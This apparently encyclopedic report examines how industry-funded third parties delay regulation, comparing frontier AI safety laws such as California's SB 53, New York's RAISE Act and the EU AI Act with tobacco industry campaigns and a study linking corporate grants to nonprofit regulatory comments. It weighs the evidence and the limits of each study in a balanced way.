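# Industry-funded third parties and the delay of frontier AI regulation

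## Industry-funded third parties and how disputes slow a rule

An industry-funded third party is an organisation or person that speaks on a proposed rule in its own name while receiving money from a company or investor with a stake in that rule. Trade associations, think tanks, campaign coalitions, university researchers and political committees can all qualify. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded such third parties long before AI developers did. The term does not refer to the third-party auditors that some AI laws call for, which are outside firms that check whether a developer complies.

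Opposition of this kind may defeat a rule, dilute it or delay it. A diluted rule still passes, but without some of its duties, penalties or coverage. Delay adds months before a duty binds anyone. Dilution and delay can occur separately, since a bill can pass on schedule with half its duties removed, or take effect two years late with every clause intact.

### What frontier AI rules require, and of whom

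Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since capability is hard to write into a statute, laws often use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine have the developer write a safety plan, publish it (often with redactions), assess whether the model has dangerous capabilities, and put safeguards in place. Most also provide for incident reports and whistleblower protection.

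Little of this was new to the companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces the safety plan to policies that developers began publishing voluntarily in September 2023. It counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. So the cost of writing a plan can hardly be the only reason anyone fights these laws. Enforcement, audits and fear of what a first law might lead to seem more likely reasons.

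*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 give them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when the danger is imminent. The maximum fine is $1 million in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

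Only Illinois requires an annual outside audit, starting in January 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer followed its own published plan, but not whether the plan's safeguards are adequate, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that large developers in California and New York must send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

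The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission may also designate a smaller model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Companies with models above the threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

A rule's regulated parties are the companies it places duties on, and for frontier AI they are few. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number under SB 53 at roughly five to eight. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, from two developers. The counts probably differ because developers seldom publish their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed that threshold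 by the end of 2028, though one company may own many of them.

Affected actors are the regulated parties plus everyone else who bears a real cost from the rule. People often disagree about who belongs in this group. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors feared indirect costs for their portfolio companies, most of which are far too small for SB 53 to regulate. Such a fear is only a claim until someone shows the cost, so it makes sense to count these claims separately.

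### Who speaks, and who pays

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, used federal lobbying disclosures to identify 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings, counting each lobbyist once per client. The US Chamber of Commerce, a trade association, hired the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63.

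These numbers measure lobbyists' presence but not which side they took. They include lobbying on data centres and self-driving cars, and miss any that a client described in other words. They also leave out most of what a third party does, because writing studies and buying advertisements are not legally lobbying. What the public can learn about a group's funding depends largely on the group's legal form. The table gives the main US federal rules.

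| Third party | What it does | What it must disclose about its money |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Lobbies, testifies and sues on behalf of member companies | Quarterly reports of its lobbying topics and spending. It must name a member that pays over $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and also helps direct it, unless its website already lists that member. Its public tax return omits donors' names |
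| Coalition | Campaigns on one subject, often under a name that gives no hint of its members | Depends on its legal form; many publish a member list by choice |
| Think tank | Publishes studies, briefs officials | A public tax return without donors' names. A company's charitable foundation must list its grants; a company that gives directly need not |
| Academic | Writes papers, testifies, comments on draft rules | Journals and universities ask for declarations of interest. No general rule makes a person who comments on a draft federal rule name a funder |
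| Super PAC | Raises and spends unlimited sums on elections, without coordinating with candidates | Its donors, though a donor may itself be a nonprofit that names nobody |
| Dark money group | A nonprofit that can pay for political advertising | Need not publicly name its donors |

Think tanks and campaign groups on the EU's Transparency Register name any funder that supplies more than 10% of their budget and more than €10,000.

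A company can use several of these forms at once. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, lists three groups through which Meta opposed the RAISE Act in its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025): Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Members can also come from outside the technology industry. Tanglis and O'Grady describe an AI Infrastructure Coalition, launched in November 2025, whose members include Meta, Google and ExxonMobil and whose chairs are a former senator and a former congressman. Three months later, it had not appeared in any lobbying disclosure. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

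### An early map of industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), tried to find out which of these channels mattered. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and others who work on AI policy, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy, asked which were most relevant at the time, and then asked for examples. Two of the authors then coded the transcripts independently.

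Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and remedies officials discuss, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which covers private meetings, dinners and panels as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13. Influence through academia came up in ten, and control of information, such as a developer's silence about its training data, in nine. Media influence and the prestige of industry figures each came up in seven. Four experts thought donations and gifts were important, and a fifth expected them to become so.

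Only one of the experts interviewed mentioned procedural obstruction, saying that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies. No general-purpose AI rules were then being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU, so there was little to obstruct, and the interviews cannot settle whether AI companies use delay as a tactic. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured US AI policy, meaning that its influence had led to outcomes against the public interest, but many worried about how much influence it had.

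The study's sample is small, with seventeen interviewees found partly through the authors' own contacts. Its counts of mentions show what the experts had in mind, which may differ from what worked. The study is more useful for its account of how industry influence reaches government. One expert called industry consensus by far the biggest channel, because governments tend to defer to it. Two others thought that larger corporations can have more say in a trade association's decisions. Together, these remarks suggest that one company's view can be presented to legislators as the view of an industry.

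### Why the messenger matters

A company can oppose a bill in its own name without paying anyone, but it gains from having somebody else object because listeners can infer more from that objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislator thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the company would oppose it either way. The company's opposition then carries no information and should not change the legislator's estimate. Now suppose an economist objects who, as far as the legislator knows, opposes 80% of bad bills and 20% of good ones. That objection should shift the odds that the bill is bad from even to 4 to 1. A second such economist who reached the same view independently should raise them to 16 to 1.

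If the company searched for two economists who already disliked the bill, and would have kept searching until it found them, their objections are no more informative than the company's own. A legislator who does not know about the search still moves to 16 to 1. This can happen even when both economists are sincere. But it depends on the listener not knowing about the money, and experienced legislative staff often have a fair idea who pays whom, so the real effect is surely smaller than the calculated one. Disclosure should reduce it further, although most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence.

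Sincerity is a poor test of whether opposition is manufactured. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support people whose real convictions already suit it. Funded opposition is manufactured only if it both passes for independent and would be absent or much smaller without an interested party's money. The Chamber of Commerce speaking openly for its members does not qualify, however much it spends. Nor does a professor with a company grant who would have said the same thing to the same audience without it.

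The hard case is a sincere critic who has a few hundred readers until a funder pays for staff, advertisements and flights to hearings. The critic believes the argument, but most of its reach comes from the funder. If the critic then appears at those hearings as a disinterested expert, the opposition is manufactured. The same test applies to groups funded to argue for stricter rules, including those funded by an AI company or investor. CSIS notes that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the EU's code of practice and the US state bills, in some cases with the same philanthropic funders.

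### How objections add up to delay

A rule passes through a series of venues, which are bodies that can change, stop or postpone it. For a state law, these include the legislature, the governor, sometimes an agency, and the courts. Voters are also a venue because they can remove a bill's sponsor. So is Congress, which can override state laws through preemption. "Floor preemption" leaves stricter state laws in force.

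Disputes can slow a rule when one funder pays several third parties and each raises a different objection. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had heard that regulation would hand the AI race to China, that it would damage open-source software and that more safety means less innovation. Each objection needs an answer, which takes time. A committee amends the bill and votes again. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a federal agency has to consider the comments it receives before it issues a final rule. A judge may suspend the law while a case runs. If the funder loses in one venue, the dispute can move to another, where the same objections are raised before people who have not heard the answers.

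An invented example shows how the months might accumulate. A rule has to clear n venues one after another, and a round of deliberation in each takes t months. There are k independent objectors, and each has a chance q of sending the rule back for another round in the same venue. The rule gets through a round only if every objector fails, which happens with probability (1−q)^k. The average number of rounds per venue is 1 divided by that probability, so the expected time in months is

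n·t / (1−q)^k

With four venues, six months a round and q at 0.1, the rule takes 24 months if nobody objects. One objector raises that to 26.7 months, and five raise it to 40.6. Adding a fifth venue while keeping the five objectors raises it to 50.8 months.

The number of objectors and the number of venues amplify each other's effect on delay. The fifth venue adds 10.2 months when there are five objectors and 6.7 months when there is one. The formula also shows how easily the effect of money can be overstated. If three of the five would have objected without payment, the rule would have taken 32.9 months anyway, so the payments added 7.7 months of delay, not the full 16.6. The evidence base (the studies, measurements and incidents available during the debate that bear on whether the harm is real and whether the rule would reduce it) probably affects q, how often an objection succeeds, and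 the number of affected actors probably affects k, how many people object.

Real cases often violate the model's assumptions in several ways. Objectors who repeat one another are not independent. If all five make the same point, one answer deals with them all, and the estimate falls back to 26.7 months. Venues can also work in parallel. If all four took up the rule at once, it would wait only for the slowest, about 17 months on average instead of 40.6.

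When there is a fixed deadline, opposition that would otherwise only delay a rule can defeat it, or weaken it if the sponsors trade away clauses to save the bill. If a legislative session leaves time for only one round in each venue, a rule with one objector has a 66% chance of clearing all four venues, and a rule with five objectors has a 12% chance. A start date already written into law has the opposite effect, because it stands until somebody with the power to move it does so, no matter how many people object.

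### Five questions for every case

A rule that arrives late after a paid campaign may have been late for other reasons. The same five questions help to judge whether the campaign caused the delay, for both cigarettes and AI models.

1. Who paid, and did they disclose it? The payment may be visible from one side only, for example in a foundation's list of grants when the think tank that received the money names no donors. Given how little some groups have to reveal, a blank record does not prove that nobody paid.

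2. Did the position follow the money? A group that changed its stance after a grant, or took up a subject it had always ignored, gives better evidence than one that held the same view ten years earlier. In the second case the money bought volume at most.

3. Did decision-makers adopt the argument? The places to look are amendments, veto messages and court rulings, and a mention is not enough. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They also left mass-comment campaigns out of their own data, since earlier research had found that these have little measurable influence on final rules.

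4. Did the timetable move? This means comparing the date on which a duty was to bind somebody with the date on which it did, and keeping any dropped clauses in a separate account.

5. What else could explain it? Elections, unfinished technical standards, a governor's own doubts and opposition that nobody paid for can all hold up a rule. Tran and colleagues repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. The same caution applies to a match between a group's wishes and a late start date.

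## Tobacco: delay against strong evidence

Tobacco is the best-documented case of paid opposition to regulation because the companies' internal documents became public. Smith and McDaniel (2016) write in a commentary on *The Policy Dystopia Model* that a researcher received a few thousand leaked documents in 1994. Millions more came out in 1998 under a legal settlement between the industry and 46 US states. The documents show what the companies intended and whom they paid, which outsiders usually have to infer. Scientists also established tobacco's harm early, so the case gives some idea of how long paid opposition can delay a rule when the evidence is strong.

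### The research committee

In 1950, a British and an American study each found that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Press interest grew, and in December 1953 the heads of the largest US cigarette companies met to agree on a joint response. They created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and in a January 1954 newspaper advertisement the industry pledged to fund research into smoking and health. *Tobacco Industry Tactics*, on the website Tobacco Tactics by tobacco-control researchers at the University of Bath, describes the committee's purpose as casting doubt on legitimate science.

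The committee gave grants to university scientists, largely for basic research on cancer and other diseases. Even sound research could help the companies, because a steady flow of it supported the claim that the cause of lung cancer was an open question.

The companies knew more than they admitted. In 1953, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies for the company and concluded that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In public, executives kept to a script based on the premise that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer. David Kessler, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for much of the 1990s, wrote that lawyers had drafted the script and that every executive in the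 public eye had to learn it. In *The Corporate Playbook*, Snowdon (2025) quotes this account and largely accepts it, although he criticises the public health movement and works at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London.

Readers could tell from the committee's name who paid for it, so a disclosure rule would have changed little. The sponsors concealed why they paid and how they themselves read the evidence.

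### Restaurants, unions and local laws

The dispute widened in the 1980s, when research on secondhand smoke gave cities a reason to restrict smoking indoors. The restrictions placed duties on restaurants, bars and employers rather than on cigarette makers, so the tobacco companies had many possible allies. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) quotes a 1989 Philip Morris document on the secondhand smoke debate. The company would sometimes speak under its own name and sometimes "need to speak as independent scientists, scientific groups and businessmen".

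Ulucanlar and colleagues sort the industry's recruits by their connection to tobacco. Growers and wholesalers earned their living from it. Restaurants, hotels and grocers might lose some trade if the industry's forecasts were right. Trade unions and women's groups had no business interest in cigarettes, and the industry reached them by supporting their causes, such as fairer taxes or campaigns against domestic violence. The researchers identified more than 50 alliances with groups that had no commercial stake, and at least 15 organisations through which the industry had staged grassroots opposition.

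The tobacco industry usually gave money as membership fees or as support for projects and training. In 1983, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's US lobbying body, set up a separate committee as a buffer between itself and the unions. Recruits received media training, petition templates and politicians' phone numbers.

Some of the industry's forecasts were far too high. When Minnesota planned to confine menthol cigarettes to liquor stores and adult-only tobacco shops, the industry predicted catastrophic losses for convenience stores. The stores did stand to lose money, but independent research put the losses at about a sixth of the industry's forecast, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Flavoured and Menthol Tobacco in the US*.

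Local laws were also hard for the industry to fight because there were so many of them. A company that defeated a smoking ban in one city could lose in the next, and its allies could not attend every council meeting. The industry responded by supporting state preemption, in which a state law, often a weak one, barred cities from passing anything stricter. A single state law could cancel local ordinances and prevent new ones. Until then, the extra venues had, unusually, helped supporters of the bans, who could win city by city. Ulucanlar and colleagues trace this use of preemption through the 1980s and 1990s, and preemption is now central to the dispute over state AI laws. In 1994, Philip Morris also tried to change Colorado's rules to make it harder for citizens to put tobacco measures on the ballot.

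### How long the rules took

| Interval | Length | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| First strong studies (1950) to the US Surgeon General's report on smoking and lung cancer (January 1964) | 14 years | Partly the time the science needed, partly the industry's campaign of doubt |
| That report to the first US pack warnings (January 1966) | 2 years | Mostly ordinary lawmaking |
| Pack warnings to the end of cigarette advertising on US radio and television (January 1971) | 5 years | Partly a clause in the warning law that stopped regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969 |
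| Larger pack warnings in Canada (1993) | 11 months | Companies' appeals to trade agreements |
| Congress's order for graphic pack warnings (2009) to the present | 17 years so far | Largely lawsuits by tobacco companies |
| Congress's exemption of menthol (2009) to a proposed ban (April 2022) | 13 years | The exemption itself, then slow action by the FDA |
| Planned start of California's ban on flavoured tobacco (January 2021) to its actual start (December 2022) | Almost 24 months | A referendum campaign with tobacco industry backing |

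The documents explain the short intervals better than the long ones. In the foreword to Snowdon's paper, Kristian Niemietz writes that epidemiologists had established the risks of smoking reasonably well by the end of the 1950s, though some ambiguity remained. So several of the first 14 years went to research that was needed anyway. About two in five American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, tobacco-growing states had powerful members in Congress, and no federal agency had general authority over cigarettes until 2009. Any of these could have slowed a rule even without the industry's research committee. The doubt the industry promoted probably added years to the delay, but nobody can say how many.

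Ulucanlar and colleagues attribute the 11-month delay to Canada's pack warnings directly to the companies' use of trade agreements. They also quote a British American Tobacco document that recommended using trade-law arguments to lobby governments even when the arguments were "not conclusive in themselves". The companies could gain time from a legal claim they did not expect to win.

The mechanism of delay is even clearer in California, where a state law that faces a referendum is suspended until the vote. A group called the California Coalition for Fairness requested a referendum within days of the governor signing the flavour ban in August 2020. The coalition gave no details of its members, as Tobacco Tactics notes, but one of the people behind the request was a lawyer who had worked for R.J. Reynolds. Voters upheld the ban in November 2022, but the delay had let the companies sell flavoured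 tobacco for almost two extra years.

The delay of graphic cigarette warnings is weaker evidence about third parties, because the companies sued in their own names and judges found merit in their case. A federal court struck down the first set of images in 2012. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that an appeals court upheld the delay of a second set in August 2026 because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by adding two new warnings.

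### The menthol ban

When Congress banned flavoured cigarettes in 2009, it exempted menthol, as Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold (2025) explain in *Into the Ashtray*. Menthol numbs the throat and makes smoke easier to inhale. By the time the FDA proposed a ban in April 2022, researchers had estimated that menthol cigarettes caused 378,000 premature deaths in the United States between 1980 and 2018, and that a ban could prevent 650,000 over four decades.

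The FDA extended the public comment period from 60 days to 90. *Public Comments and Federal Rulemaking for Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (Villanti, Tomaino and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 246,808 comments on the menthol rule and a companion rule on cigars. The researchers used software to find recurring phrases and separate form letters from unique comments. Of the 175,285 menthol comments, 97% were form letters, and 44% contained text that the researchers could trace to particular tobacco companies. Of the cigar comments, only 10% did.

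Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* describes how the companies emailed their customers during the comment period and directed them to company websites, where visitors could choose from a menu of prewritten arguments. The site then assembled a personalised letter and sent it to the FDA. The roughly 236,000 form letters in the two dockets matched 17 templates, so the agency could have dealt with their substance by answering 17 letters.

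The campaign generated many comments, but it may not have changed which side had more. Without the comments that contained traceable company text, the menthol docket would still have held nearly 98,000. Among the 3,342 unique menthol comments, 96% opposed the ban, most often because of lost sales and revenue (35%) or fear of an illicit market (25%). Some of these commenters may also have been responding to a company's appeal. People who write to a regulator are a poor sample of the public anyway, and *The U.S. Federal Menthol Ban* cites two opinion studies that found no majority for or against the ban.

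The FDA missed its August 2023 deadline for a final rule. It sent the text to the White House that October, and another deadline passed in March 2024. In April 2024, the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, postponed the rule indefinitely, citing "an immense amount of feedback" and the need for more conversations. Steven Balla, a specialist in rulemaking at George Washington University, told The Examination for *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) that it was unusual to cite the number of comments, because agencies normally respond to substance rather than volume.

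The official reason may not have been the real one. 2024 was an election year, President Biden needed Black voters, and about 80% of Black smokers use menthols. The Examination reports that the White House held dozens of meetings on the ban, some of them with civil rights and police organisations that had taken tobacco money. These organisations argued that a ban would lead to illicit sales and biased policing. The rule would have applied to companies that make and sell cigarettes, not to people who smoke them, and researchers found no such harm after bans in Canada and the EU. But civil rights organisations could have distrusted the police without the industry's influence, and the industry had donated to Black organisations for decades, so it is hard to establish whether the money affected their position. An investigation cited by Tobacco Tactics found that some consultants for Reynolds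 American did not always declare their links to the company.

President Trump's administration withdrew the proposal on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. A Reynolds subsidiary had given $10 million to a super PAC that supported him, and the Network for Public Health Law infers that the donation contributed to the withdrawal. The timing is consistent with that, although a president who dislikes regulation might have withdrawn the rule without the donation. The ban was to take effect a year after publication, so a rule published in August 2023 would have applied from August 2024. Instead, 17 months of postponement left the proposal for a new administration to withdraw.

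### What the two sides cited

In 2014, the FDA proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and asked, among other things, whether to limit flavours. Hemmerich and colleagues (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, selected key comments on flavours and assessed the weight and credibility of the sources they cited. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on work that was not peer reviewed and was affected by conflicts of interest.

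This fits the idea that the industry supplies its allies with evidence as well as money. But e-cigarettes had reached the US market only in 2007, so there was less independent research to cite than there was for cigarettes. Peer review and funding are also only indirect signs of quality, and a study with a conflict of interest can still be correct. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, which examined a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes, shows that some people reached the industry's position on a question that was still open without working for the industry. Among the organisations that cited the most popular studies on flavours, two from industry and two health organisations argued that flavours help smokers quit, while eleven others stressed the appeal of flavours to young people and non-smokers.

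### The Policy Dystopia Model

Ulucanlar and colleagues built the Policy Dystopia Model to classify everything the tobacco industry does to influence policy, using 65 papers on tobacco taxes and marketing rules. They coded each argument and action in the papers, grouped similar ones and revised the groups as they read. The name comes from the future they found described throughout the industry's arguments, in which the proposed policy has failed and everyone is worse off.

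The arguments exaggerate a policy's costs and deny its benefits. According to them, a tax will destroy jobs, help smugglers, breach trade law or punish the poor, while the evidence is inadequate and the policy would not work. The model pairs each argument with the sort of person who can make it most credibly, so a wide range of claimed costs requires many kinds of speakers. A police officer warns about smuggling, a social reformer calls the tax regressive, and a concerned citizen objects to the nanny state.

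The model divides the industry's actions into five strategies. Companies manage coalitions, which includes recruiting allies, inventing them and splitting opponents. They manage information by commissioning studies and attacking other people's. They seek direct influence over officials, and they sue. The fifth strategy is smuggling. R.J. Reynolds created both an anti-smuggling group and a company that maintained its own smuggling networks in Canada, and the industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax increase reversed.

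The tobacco industry prefers to defeat a rule, but settles for delaying or weakening it when it cannot. It may later try to overturn the rule or get round it. *The policy implementation playbook* gives examples from flavour bans, including products sold as "non-menthol" that contained high levels of menthol.

The model is useful as a checklist, and the menthol comments of 2022 fit its categories well, but it does not measure how often a tactic succeeds. The research behind it also started by rejecting the assumption that corporate lobbying is open and honest, and most of the evidence came from rich countries, some of it decades old.

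### Snowdon's objection

Health campaigners have since applied the idea of a tobacco "playbook" to food, alcohol, gambling and social media, and critics now apply it to AI companies. Snowdon replies that the playbook describes ordinary politics. None of the 35 studies of "unhealthy" industries listed in a 2023 review compared those industries with a harmless one. He argues that such studies also don't examine whether paid opponents behave differently from unpaid ones.

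He supplies his own comparison, the campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban, using articles by staff of the pressure group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH). ASH's campaign used at least five of the six categories in an earlier classification of tobacco tactics. It lobbied MPs, commissioned research within months to answer a minister's objections, and formed a coalition with medical bodies and trade unions. It set out to split the hospitality trade from the tobacco industry and raised the threat of legal action by employees. It also pushed for local bans first so that businesses would accept a national law as the lesser evil.

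The comparison convincingly shows only that building a coalition or threatening to sue is not in itself proof of a company's bad faith. Snowdon's paper names no funder, which matters for judging his independence but does not weaken the example. He also concedes that the real scandal in tobacco was that executives suppressed unfavourable evidence and hid what they knew about addiction and disease.

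Nothing in the ASH campaign resembles a company denying in public what its own staff had told it, so the point about private knowledge of harm still holds despite the objection. A related fault is refusing to look for an answer, as when the Tobacco Institute dropped a proposed study of how children view smoking because it doubted that the results would suit it. Snowdon's comparison also includes no equivalent to running a smuggling network.

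Concealed funding also distinguishes the tobacco industry's third parties from ASH. A minister could discount ASH's claims, but would not know to discount those of a consultant with an undeclared tobacco contract. Ulucanlar and colleagues cite 25 of the 65 papers in their review for examples of hidden industry links, so the practice was not rare. The two sides differ less clearly in how they coordinated their allies. ASH's partners ran their own campaigns but kept to an agreed strategy that ASH had originally drafted, so they were not fully independent either. But doctors' organisations would very likely have supported a smoking ban without ASH, while a union with no stake in cigarettes might never have mentioned tobacco taxes without the industry.

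Snowdon's argument is stronger when he questions claims about the effect of industry campaigns. He says one study of an Australian inquiry into alcohol and pregnancy examined submissions from five industry groups, left out 87 others, and concluded that governments were beholden to the industry because ministers had not adopted warning labels. The same tactics appear in both winning and losing campaigns, so their presence cannot explain the result. Attributing a delay to a campaign requires identifying a step that actually held up the law, such as the referendum in California.

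## Company grants and comments on US federal rules

Few industries have had to open their files as the tobacco companies did, so researchers need public records to find out whom other companies pay. US federal agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, and corporate foundations report their grants to the tax authority. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combines these records to test whether nonprofits are more likely to comment on a rule after a company with a stake in it has given them money.

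### From proposal to final rule

Congress often writes laws in broad terms and leaves the details to a federal agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency generally has to follow a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment, usually within 30 to 60 days. The agency then considers the comments and publishes the final rule with an explanation of its reasons and how it dealt with the comments.

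The agency can lose time at several points. It may begin by asking for ideas in an advance notice, with its own comment period. It may extend a deadline, as the FDA did with its menthol ban. If the agency changes the proposal substantially, it may publish a supplemental notice and invite comments again. A complicated rule can take years to get through these stages.

A court can also strike down the finished rule if the agency skipped a step or ignored a serious objection. Levin (2025) explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court described the duty to consider and respond to comments as a requirement of the 1946 Act. Judges had previously treated it as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. The law review article *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* argues that appeals courts have added requirements not found in the Act, and that new technology has helped sophisticated parties game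 the process. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to answer even weak objections at length.

### Matching grants to comments

Bertrand and colleagues started with 1,397 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016, and found charitable foundations for 532 of them. A foundation has to list every grant above $5,000 in its tax return, but the list omits recipients' identification numbers, so the researchers matched recipients by name, city and state. They then downloaded nearly a million comments posted by organisations on the government's website between 2003 and 2016, and used software to find those from the companies and their grantees. They counted everything an organisation sent about one rule in one year as a single comment, so that letter-writing campaigns would not dominate the data. This left 16,008 company comments and 52,488 grantee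 comments.

Next, they took every possible pairing of a company and a nonprofit in each year, and checked whether the two had commented on the same rule. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, so this happened in only 0.175% of cases. Their main equation was

C = β₀ + β₁·D + (pair effect) + (year effect) + error

C is 1 if the company and the nonprofit commented on the same rule that year, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the company's foundation gave the nonprofit money that year or the year before. The pair effect accounts for how often the two usually comment on the same rule. So β₁ measures how much more often a pair does this in the year of a grant or the year after than in other years.

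| What the comparison allows for | Rise in joint commenting after a recent grant (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 |
| The year, and how active each organisation generally is | 0.727 |
| The year, and the pair's usual tendency to comment together | 0.133 |
| The pair's usual tendency, and how active each organisation was that year | 0.080 |

The fall from 1.167 to 0.133 means that shared interests explain almost nine-tenths of the raw link. For example, a drug company funds health charities, and both comment on health rules. The remaining 0.133 points equal 76% of the 0.175% average, and this 76% rise is the study's best-known result. With the strictest controls, the rise is 46%.

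The 76% can mislead because it is relative to an average that includes millions of pairs that never shared a grant. Pairs with a recent grant commented together in roughly 1.3% of cases, and the rise of 0.133 percentage points is only about a tenth of that. Even if the grants caused the whole rise, about nine in ten of these pairs' joint comments would have happened anyway.

Joint commenting rose sharply after a company's first grant to a nonprofit, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to long-standing common interests. Under the strictest controls, joint commenting was not associated with a grant the following year, so companies do not seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for earlier comments.

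Agencies often encounter these ties. About one in ten of the average company's comments had a companion comment from a nonprofit it had recently funded. On rules that the government classifies as significant, often because of their economic effect, agencies received three comments from financially linked nonprofits for every five from companies. About half of those nonprofit comments involved a recent grant.

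The link between grants and comments was stronger for contentious rules and in concentrated industries. Frontier AI rules would probably be contentious and apply to a concentrated industry, although the data end in 2016. Nonprofits that specialise in research or policy commented more than others, but their commenting seemed less responsive to grants. The evidence for this difference in responsiveness is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that think tanks behave like the average charity.

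### Similar words and the agency's attention

Bertrand and colleagues also tested whether nonprofits wrote more like their donors after a grant. Their software gave each word in a comment a weight, with rarer words counting for more, and then compared the weights in the nonprofit's comment with those in the donor's. After a grant, the two comments were more similar than usual by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This is a small change, enough to move a pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd if the similarity scores followed a bell curve. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards. Other versions of the test gave between 3.2% and 6.5%.

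A nonprofit can use a company's vocabulary to argue against it, so the researchers also compared how negative the comments were. They found no sign that grantees used similar wording to oppose their donors. But they also found no sign that a grant made the two organisations' tone more alike, so the similar wording is fairly weak evidence that nonprofits changed their position.

One example shows how hard it is to tell from a single case whether a grant influenced a comment. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. In 2011, both objected to a rule that would have made banks keep a share of the risk on many mortgages, and both warned that it would shut borrowers out. In Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, the institute's chief executive said that funding had never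 influenced its advocacy, and that similar comments from banks were evidence that it had persuaded them. Since cheaper mortgages are part of the institute's mission, it could well have objected without the grant.

The study's last test compared how agencies responded to companies that had commented on the same rule, with and without a recent grantee that also commented. For companies with such a grantee, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited these companies 33% more often. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed either result.

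Wells Fargo, for instance, complained that the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' speculative trading, seemed to require checks on every transaction. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a grant from Wells Fargo, also called the rule too complex. The regulators discussed the objection and changed the wording of an exemption to address it, though other commenters had raised the same concern.

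An agency may also discuss an argument to reject it. Bertrand and colleagues used the discussion because the binding text of a rule is too terse to compare with a comment. They claim only that, "at the very least", the company gets more attention. The citation result depends on leaving out agencies that seldom name commenters. When those agencies were included, the estimates were much smaller and some were no longer statistically significant.

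### Why a funded nonprofit agrees with its donor

A company may pay a nonprofit to take its side, or it may find one that already agrees and pay for the staff time to comment. Bertrand and colleagues can't observe intent, so their statistics can't fully separate the two cases, but they give examples of both.

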